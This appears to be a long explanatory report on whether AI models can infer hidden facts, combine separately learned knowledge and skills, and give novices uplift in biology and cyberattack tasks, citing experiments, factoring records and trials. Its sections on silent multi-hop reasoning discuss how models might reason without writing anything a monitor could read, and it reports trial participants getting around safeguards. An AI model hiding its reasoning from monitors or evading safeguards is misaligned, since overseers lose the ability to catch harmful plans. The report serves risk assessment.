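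A model that infers a missing fact may get it wrong. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open-weight models on facts about invented people. The training data included where everyone lived, but the language of only a fifth of them. The models had to infer the rest, for example that someone who lives in Paris speaks French, and all five did so almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced this sensible link with an arbitrary one between a person's country and the programming language they used. The models often extended that pattern to new people too.

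The score was the average position of the expected answer in a model's ranking of ten candidates, where 0 means first place. Llama 3 8B scored 0.00 when the link between city and language was real, and between 0.63 and 1.18 on the four kinds of invented link. Qwen 2 7B did poorly on some of the invented links. It scored 4.55, about what a random ranking would give, when the researchers had paired cities with the wrong languages.

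To explain the pattern, Huang and colleagues studied a tiny model with a single layer, in which two matrices, *W*_O and *W*_V, turn the model's input into an answer. Training tends to find a solution where the product *W*_O*W*_Vᵀ has a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Roughly, this favours a few shared patterns over many separate ones. The model tends to store one pattern for everybody in Paris rather than one for each person, so it assigns a newcomer to Paris whatever the other Parisians have, whether that is French or a programming language. When the researchers merged the two matrices into one before training, the model could not make the inference.

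The same tendency therefore produces both good and bad inferences, and it does not separate real causes from coincidences. A model might give a plausible but wrong answer about a subject that its developer had removed from the training data. A user who already knew the subject could check the answer, but a novice usually could not. In a dangerous field, this makes a recovered fact less useful to novices, who would need it most.

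### From clues to an explanation

Sometimes the training data does state a fact, and the model has difficulty recognising when it applies. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation. For example, if rain makes lawns wet and the lawn is wet, it has probably rained, although a sprinkler could also be the cause.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this with three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots, with no sample conversations. They then showed each model some replies in the style of one chatbot and asked the model what its own name was. The descriptions were only in the training data and the replies only in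 the prompt, so the model had to combine the two to give the right name.

GPT-4o could do this for Pangolin. It called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before it saw any replies, and at least 84% of the time after it saw one or more in German. It did not recognise Albatross, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies. GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of this ability for any of the three. The researchers suspect it is too small, but they tested only two models.

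In a second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds, using replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A copy that had already learned the chatbot descriptions averaged 50% such words after four rounds, while a copy without them needed all seven, so the descriptions had apparently made the behaviour easier to learn. The copy with the descriptions also became more likely to call itself Axolotl during the first two rounds, but this mostly declined afterwards. GPT-4o mini did not benefit significantly from the descriptions.

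Success on one chatbot out of three is weak evidence. But if larger models prove better at this, any safeguard that checks prompts could miss the danger, because a prompt could contain one harmless clue and the model could supply the rest from its training without writing anything down.

### Changes in character

Harmless training data can also change how a model tends to behave. Evans gives the example of a model that learned to pick the risky option in financial decisions from data that never used the word "risk", and then described itself as "risk-loving". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single steering vector can reproduce learned behaviour of this kind.

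Such changes can be hard to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of an open-weight model on fewer than 100 examples each. One was trained to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies changed their answers to political questions, but mostly in similar ways, with no clear lean to either side. They also became less coherent. Terry suggests that they may just have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do.

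These experiments are about disposition, not technical competence. A model that takes more risks or has acquired opinions about immigration has not learned how to do anything dangerous, so its change of character is not evidence that it has assembled a skill. However, as with scattered hints, a reviewer who judged Terry's examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong with them.

### The distance from a city to a dangerous capability

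The models were fine-tuned on thousands of documents about each hidden fact and little else. In pre-training, a few hints might be scattered among billions of documents on other subjects. Treutlein and colleagues thought this could make the inference harder, but that more varied data might help. The hidden facts were also simple, mostly a place, a number or a short formula. A dangerous capability would require many facts in the right order, as well as the practical skills whose absence held back real weapons programmes. None of the experiments tested whether a model could recover hazardous knowledge.

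Even with simple facts, a model that learned to predict the data could not always state the rule behind it. In the discussion below the LessWrong post, one of the researchers compared how well the models predicted function values outside their training range with how well they defined the same functions, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model predicted 1.75*x* well within its training range, but when asked to define the function, it gave 2*x*, 3.5*x* and even 15.72*x*.

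In 2024 the researchers thought it unlikely that models could already make safety-relevant inferences of this kind. They expected the ability to improve with model size, but were unsure whether it would ever become dangerous. They noted that nearly every task they tried worked once they adjusted its difficulty. But they had chosen tasks they expected to work, so this doesn't show how common such inferences are outside the laboratory.

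Even a better model can recover a deleted fact only if the remaining documents imply it, as the distances implied Paris. One of the researchers pointed out in the same discussion that people learned some facts only through extensive experiments, and guessed that such facts would be extremely hard for a model to learn if a developer removed the whole subject from its training data.

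## Can a model combine facts and skills that it learned separately?

Often nobody has removed either premise of a conclusion from the training data, and the two appear in unrelated documents. A model that has learned both may or may not be able to combine them. Models make few mistakes combining simple facts when they can write out their reasoning first. They do far worse when they must answer immediately, although the best models have improved a good deal at this since 2022. Longer tasks are also harder, because a small chance of error at each step adds up to a large chance of failure overall.

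### The compositionality gap

To answer a two-hop question such as "Who is the spouse of the singer of *Imagine*?", a model has to connect the song to John Lennon and Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge because he links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, tested GPT-3 models on thousands of questions that require combining two facts, and also asked for each fact separately. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model got wrong among those where it knew both facts. The gap was roughly 40% for small and large models alike, so a model that knew both facts behind 100 questions answered about 60 of them correctly. The larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining the ones they knew. The gap narrowed when the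 models wrote out the intermediate steps.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the same gap in newer models, including versions of Llama 3, and on a wider range of tasks. One task was to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, and another was to add 100 to a number and double the result.

### Invented couples

When a question combines two real facts, it is hard to know whether a model joined them or memorised the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

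For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the marriage, the birthplace, and the two-hop question answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, which were held out for testing, it included only the marriage and the birthplace, in separate documents. The researchers worded every question and answer in 30 ways, which produced 68,580 pairs, 54,000 of them from the first 450 triplets. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data, then asked each model the two-hop questions about the held-out triplets.

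All four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they used a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The researchers could also measure the probabilities that the two open-weight models gave to different cities. These models gave the right city about as much probability as a city from a random other question, so they do not seem to have been close to the answer.

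One possible explanation is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. A model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, so it has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. But if models stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy would be around 50% instead of zero. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway by training the marriages into Llama's lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still failed. They also added a training signal that pushed the model to represent Hay internally whenever it read a question about Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the questions in its training data, but not for new ones.

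But Llama 3 8B could answer some of the held-out questions directly if the marriage and the birthplace were in the same training document. It could also do so without fine-tuning if both facts were in the prompt, shuffled among facts about ten other triplets. The researchers suspect that a shared document lets the model link Russ to Showing without going through Hay. If so, whoever put both facts in one document had already done much of the work of combining them.

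The model also had some success when only one of the facts was invented. For example, it learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and already knew from pre-training who had created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts like this, Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. It would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it knew, so it combined them roughly a third of the time when it knew both. The disguised cities in *Connecting the Dots* fit this pattern, since those models learned the code for Paris during fine-tuning but already knew about French food.

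This mixed case is probably the most relevant to dangerous knowledge, because a model that learns one new fact in a specialist field usually has a lot of older knowledge to combine it with. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference. For the complete failures, they guess that the model stores Hay in one form when she is the answer to a lookup, but needs her in another form to start the next one. Having the model write the name down would solve this, because it then reads the name as part of its input.

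### False successes and false failures

A model can answer a two-hop question about the real world without making either hop. Many web pages mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so a model may simply associate the song with her. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly guess "the United States" because it has often seen the actress and the country mentioned together, or because it has learned that the United States is a common answer.

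To prevent this, Yang and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models could still combine about 80% of the facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but only around 5% when it was a year. An average over all the questions would have hidden this difference, so single figures for two-hop reasoning are hard to trust.

Artificial experiments can also underestimate what models can do. Later experiments by Balesni and colleagues showed that models can sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing anything down, but their first experiment alone would have been good evidence that models cannot. Developers who relied on it might have wrongly concluded that they could catch any complicated plan by reading a model's written reasoning. Invented facts that a model learned from 30 versions of the same sentence may be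 harder for it to use than real facts, which appear in many different contexts in its training data.

A developer who filters training data could find and remove the documents from which a model would memorise a dangerous answer. If the model works out the answer instead, there are no such documents to remove, and the answer is just as useful to somebody who wants it.

### What larger models can do without writing

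In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested newer models on combining real facts that are unlikely to appear together. The models had to reply with only the answer. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few documents would connect these facts. Greenblatt designed the questions so that a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

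| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the question but give the model more text to process before it answers. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions right. Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. He thought it slightly less than 10% likely that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

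Progress has not been uniform, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. Greenblatt also ran a test that another researcher, Leo Gao, had proposed in January 2023 to settle whether models would still struggle with this by 2026. The test asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these scores are more likely to understate than to overstate what the best models can do now.

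This is still very hard for smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of one of those other people. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from picking one of the three years at random. The largest models of the standard design reached about 50% when the prompt had no background text, but a model could also get 50% by ruling out one year and guessing between the other two. The paper concludes that the ability emerges late in training. This would help explain why Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size but was trained on far more text, had some success with facts in its prompt.

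Models may fail to connect two facts even when they have retrieved the first one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier studies of models' internal workings found that a model often identifies the bridge correctly but then doesn't use it in its later layers.

### What a chain of thought adds

Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions correctly when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it scored below Opus 4's 31% even on the two-hop questions. Nearly all of these two-hop errors came from failing to combine facts, since the model knew 99.7% of the facts individually. If missing facts had been the only source of error, it would have answered about 99.4% (0.997²) of the two-hop questions correctly.

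A person who wants to misuse a model therefore has little reason to care how well it reasons silently. They can let it write out the steps, or ask for the singer in one message and the singer's spouse in the next. The limits on silent reasoning matter more to developers who monitor what a model writes. If the model has to write down the bridge, a monitor has a chance to see it, but that chance shrinks as models learn to reason without writing it down.

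It is unclear how much we can learn about this from trivia questions. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what realistic danger would require a model to connect such unrelated facts. Greenblatt replied that the facts a misaligned AI would need are probably much more closely associated than those in the trivia questions. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing the danger more directly by giving AI agents a harmful task while another model monitors their written reasoning.

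### From facts to skills

Skills are harder to test than facts, because no single sentence in the training data contains a skill. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) started with a list of 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor, and a list of 100 topics. They picked several skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write a short text about the topic using all of the skills. For example, a model might have to write a few sentences about gardening that include a metaphor and a red herring.

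The 101 skills form about 79 million possible sets of five, and pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.9 billion possible tasks. Most of these combinations have probably never appeared in a document, so a model that often succeeds must be doing more than copying. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while weaker models did poorly with fewer. Other language models graded most of the texts, so the exact scores may be somewhat inaccurate.

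In a follow-up study, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two smaller models on texts that combined up to three skills. The models then got better at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills that the fine-tuning had left out. This suggests that combining skills is partly a general ability that a model can learn from harmless examples. If so, a developer who trains a model to combine ordinary skills may also make it better at combining dangerous ones. But these were writing skills, and including a metaphor and a red herring in one paragraph is very different from combining chemistry with engineering.

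In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied when such abilities appear during training. They trained image generators on simple objects that differed in shape, colour and size, held back some combinations, and tracked how well the models could draw them. The ability to draw an unseen combination appeared quite suddenly, although the models learned the separate attributes gradually, because an image counts as correct only if every attribute is correct. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of three attributes right 50% of the time gets the whole object right 12.5% of the time. At 90% for each attribute, this rises to 73%.

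*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found that changing such models' internal activations could get them to produce a combination earlier in training than ordinary prompts could. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary prompts may therefore conclude that an ability is missing when it is just hard to bring out.

The best-known pessimistic result is from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on three kinds of task that require many small steps: multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time but almost always failed with five-digit numbers. The researchers argued that models match pieces of a problem to patterns from their training instead of following a general procedure, and that errors therefore build up as problems grow.

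Their measurements were sound but don't show a fixed limit. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a version of GPT-2, a far smaller and older model, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written steps. They started with worked solutions and gradually removed the steps from the training data. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model can do some parts of an arithmetic problem in parallel, so the multiplication result is weaker evidence about problems where each step depends on the last. Written mathematics is a better test of that, because one false step can ruin a proof. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, mentions that in November 2026 a research version of Claude proved that two classes of algebraic problems, known as VP and VNP, are different. That proof would be hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling on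 multi-step reasoning.

### Ten steps in a row

The multiplication that Okawa and colleagues observed applies to any task in which every step has to work. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For a task with ten steps:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
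| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a model's success rate on each step of a multi-step task rises from 80% to 95% to 99% over three releases. A developer who tests single steps will see small improvements, while one who tests only the whole task will see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities appear sudden because of such all-or-nothing scoring. The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole task done, but a developer who has also measured the steps can predict it more easily.

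Some steps in a task are much harder than others. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 10%, the whole task succeeds about 9% of the time. Raising the tenth step's success rate to 90% brings the total to about 82%. A model that supplies one missing piece can therefore make a large difference to someone who already has the rest, but almost none to someone who is missing several.

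The simple formula also assumes that nobody notices or corrects a mistake. Suppose an agent can check each step and repeat it once if it failed. A step that works 80% of the time then works 96% of the time, since both attempts fail only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The ten-step task now succeeds 66% of the time instead of 11%. If the check catches only half of the failures, the task succeeds 28% of the time. So the ability to recognise an error, which novices often lack, can matter more than a moderate improvement in skill.

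Errors are rarely independent either. A model might average 80% per step because it gets every step right in four tasks out of five and every step wrong in the fifth. It would then complete 80% of the tasks, far more than the 11% in the table. Correlated errors can also make retrying less useful. With independent errors, each attempt at the ten-step task has an 11% chance of success, and twenty attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. If the model has learned something false about step seven, it may fail in the same way all twenty times.

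For these reasons, it would be a mistake to treat the product of a model's test scores as a forecast. The formula is more useful for working out what to measure. Besides the reliability of each step, a tester needs to know whether the user can detect a failure and how much time and material another attempt would take. Both vary greatly between fields. A programmer can often test a piece of code in seconds, while a failed laboratory step may waste days of work and materials.

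### Two factoring records

In September 2026, two engineers used AI agents to turn publicly available software into a stronger codebreaking tool. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on large numbers that are each the product of two secret primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but starting from 3,233 and finding 53 and 61, which is called factoring, is harder. Factoring numbers hundreds of digits long takes an enormous amount of computing. In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. They protect nobody's data, so researchers use them to measure how strong attacks have become.

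In 2020, a team set the previous record by factoring a 250-digit (829-bit) number. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the team used open-source software, tens of thousands of machines and about 2,700 core-years of computing, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. That record lasted 16 days, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with Claude, as Weis announced in *RSA-896* (2026).

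Neither engineer needed new mathematics. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech technology site Root.cz, summarises Lu's account of his work. Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software, and moved the heaviest calculations to GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. Cognition's Devin agents helped write and speed up the code, tune its settings and organise the computation. Lu estimated that the most expensive stage had become about ten times cheaper than in the best earlier public work. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, according to Eisele.

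This is a real case of assembly. The algorithm and the software were public, and programmers ask for help speeding up code every day. Together with enough hardware, these pieces were used to factor numbers that nobody had publicly factored before.

A person directed each project and had a lot of computing power. Lu's calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days over about two weeks, an average of 350 GPUs, and he valued that computing time at roughly $414,000. Weis's took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, an average of around 1,100 GPUs. Lu had also found a factor of another famous large number in 2019. A novice with the same agents would have lacked the hardware, and might not have known which software to start from or how to tell whether the calculation was going well.

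It is also hard to say how much the agents contributed, because neither project included a comparison without AI. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, told Scientific American that factoring Lu's number was "certainly feasible" and should take about three times as much computing as the previous record (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*), so experts could probably have done it without agents, given enough time and machines. The magazine at first reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, because he had joked about using pencil and paper and had not yet published his method. The two records are good evidence that agents can help skilled engineers assemble existing tools, but they don't measure how much more those engineers can do with agents than without them.

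Factoring also suits AI agents unusually well because mistakes are easy to find. Engineers can test modified software on small numbers whose factors they already know, and anyone can confirm the final answer with a single division. In terms of the ten-step example, the agents could check their work reliably and repeat it with little effort, while someone trying to assemble a biological or chemical capability could do neither.

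Since then, AI agents have also helped improve the attacks themselves. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the cost of attacking old 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such attacks, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the number Weis broke, so another tenfold saving from better engineering would still leave it billions of times harder.

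## Do chatbots help novices bring scattered knowledge together on paper?

An uplift trial gives AI to some people and withholds it from others, a comparison that the two factoring records lacked. Since 2023, researchers have run several biology trials in which people only answered questions or wrote plans. Novices with chatbots now do much better at these tasks than novices with just the internet. But in the planning trials that checked for fatal mistakes, every plan so far has contained at least one.

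### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps people with no cooking skills plan a hot dinner for sixty guests. Cookbooks and websites contain all the facts, but no single page combines them into a plan for this kitchen and these guests. The researchers recruit forty people and toss a coin for each, so that about half get only the internet (the control group) and the rest get the internet and a chatbot. After a day, professional cooks score every plan against a fixed list, without knowing who had the chatbot. If the control group averages 30% and the chatbot group 60%, the uplift is 30 percentage points, or a factor of two.

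Random assignment matters because people who choose to use chatbots may also be more diligent or better at research. When chatbot access is assigned at random, the groups differ only in that access and by chance, and the chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

The control group can use the internet so that facts anyone can look up don't count towards the chatbot's measured benefit. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for comparing AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. But the internet keeps changing, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. This comparison measures how much AI has added since then, which may be far more than one new model adds for someone who could already use last year's.

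Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The researchers described recurring problems with changing baselines, models that developers update halfway through a study, and participants whose skill with AI varies. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for security or commercial reasons, so the public record is incomplete.

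A benchmark score measures how well a model answers fixed questions, with no user and no control group. It can overstate how much the model would help a novice, who may ask the wrong questions or misapply good answers. It can also understate the help available, since a person can ask follow-up questions and compare several models. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, models now get close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, so those tests can no longer show much improvement.

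Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, often found that participants used AI less than expected. Most of the researchers thought that a trial meant to measure the most a model could contribute should train participants to use it. Such a trial may also need a version of the model without safeguards. The result then shows how much the model could help a capable user, which may be more help than a member of the public would get from the released product.

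### The first planning trials

In January 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a trial in which twelve teams of three people planned a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and none of the plans was workable. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

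OpenAI published a larger trial the same month. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI required stronger evidence for each outcome because it had measured several, which made it more likely that one would look impressive by chance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected that this standard was too strict for such a small study, and called the results deeply worrisome.

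The dispute is about statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Suppose a trial compares 25 biologists using GPT-4 with 25 working without it, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.57 points. The trial would detect a true gain of 0.88 points only about a third of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold, and about a tenth of the time if the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5% to correct for ten comparisons. OpenAI had a good reason to correct for multiple comparisons, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

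### Anthropic's 2025 trial

Anthropic ran a similar trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

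The control group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Anthropic considered Opus 4's result too close to 2.8, so it released the model with stricter protections as a precaution.

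Because the control group averaged 25%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only four, so no model could have reached the upper threshold. The ratio is also imprecise in a trial this small. Anthropic gives a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both averages. If those margins describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12).

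Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure, so neither a plan that scored 63% nor one that scored 25% would work. Still, participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the control group, which would leave an expert less to fix.

### Eight sets of biology questions

The most detailed public study of novices comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of tasks done at a computer. The researchers classed ten participants as non-STEM. These ten had mostly studied subjects such as English, psychology and film, and they worked on six of the sets over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47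 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the other two sets, which involved coding and longer problems, and each person worked either only with AI or only without it.

Participants had between 90 minutes and 13 hours, depending on the task. The AI group could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The control group could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

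Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). Adjusted accuracy, the share of right answers, rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate. They did better on seven of the eight sets, and beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

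| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | no figure |
| Long multi-step task | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

Scores on the first two tests were low partly because the marking was strict. Each question listed several statements, and an answer counted only if the participant picked all the true ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers in a separate analysis, the AI group was still ahead.

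The novices had AI and up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes, which makes the novices' better results less impressive. It is still remarkable that someone with a degree in film could beat a specialist under those conditions.

On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than the novices with AI. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. Many of the novices would have done better by copying the model's answer, so a more trusting or more skilful user might have gained more. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many subjects, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But some participants found questions from this test and one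 other online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The exception may therefore not mean much.

### Weaknesses in the design

Only ten people answered all the questions in the six non-coding sets. Each worked both with and without AI, which removes differences in ability between the groups, but ten people can't represent novices in general. Some participants also had experience of testing language models, which most novices lack. The researchers alternated the conditions for the ten instead of assigning them at random. By contrast, the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomised all its participants and registered its design in advance.

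The Scale AI study could not be blinded, so participants knew whether they had AI. Those without it may have tried less hard, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI, particularly as most people doing written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. Other flaws could have hidden some of the benefit. Participants who learned some biology from a chatbot could use that knowledge in their next task without AI, and the researchers could not rule out that people in the control condition secretly used AI elsewhere. These problems make the size of the uplift uncertain, but they probably don't explain a gap as wide as the one between 5% and 28%.

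The finding about safeguards is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting around them, but they did not ask about this directly. They used a language model to check participants' free-text notes, and it found no sign of such difficulty in that share of cases. People may have met refusals without writing about them. The same automated check found mentions of AI refusals for 24.7% of participants with AI and, oddly, for 22.1% of those without, which suggests that it was not very reliable. Many tasks were also ordinary questions about laboratory biology that a model has little reason to refuse. Just 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the only Anthropic model that had special classifiers for biological weapons at the time.

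### Right answers and working plans

A novice cook might correctly find out how long the chicken takes, how hot the oven must be for the potatoes, and when the guests will arrive. The dinner still fails if both dishes need the only oven at the same time but at different temperatures. A grader would catch this problem by scoring the whole plan, but not by asking about each dish separately.

Of the 210 tasks in the Scale AI study, 206 belonged to the question sets. These are good evidence that AI gives novices better individual pieces of information. Some questions, such as those about why an experiment went wrong, also involve a little assembly because they require several facts at once. But a person who answers 28% of hard questions correctly is far from being able to rely on a chain of such answers.

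The long multi-step task is the closest to assembly, and it was the only one of the eight sets on which AI brought no gain. Participants did its six parts in order, and those with AI did better on one part and worse on three. The researchers suspect this happened because they had given everybody the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, AI helped on the other sets mainly by finding and selecting sources, which is an important part of assembly. The result is uncertain, however, because only about 15 people took part and the instructions accidentally left out something that the marking scheme required, so the researchers had to drop three of the ten criteria for the last part.

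A larger trial, in computer security, similarly found that AI helped novices more with parts of a task than with the whole. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave AI to half of 157 participants and set them three simulated attacks, each with several stages. AI helped novices most with the first stages. Gains in completing a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. Aguirre and colleagues think AI did more to give novices the basic skills or motivation to start than to help them throughout.

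Novices may also fail to notice which pieces are wrong. In the Scale AI study, participants with AI who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average. Those without AI were even more overconfident, averaging about 35%. A confident mistake does more damage in a plan than in a set of unrelated questions, because it can ruin every later step.

### Planning trials with 2026 models

Anthropic has continued to publish planning trials in its system cards, though many participants are now trained biologists. Publishing such trials was unusual for an AI company, at least in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic, though it evidently did not count OpenAI's older GPT-4 study.

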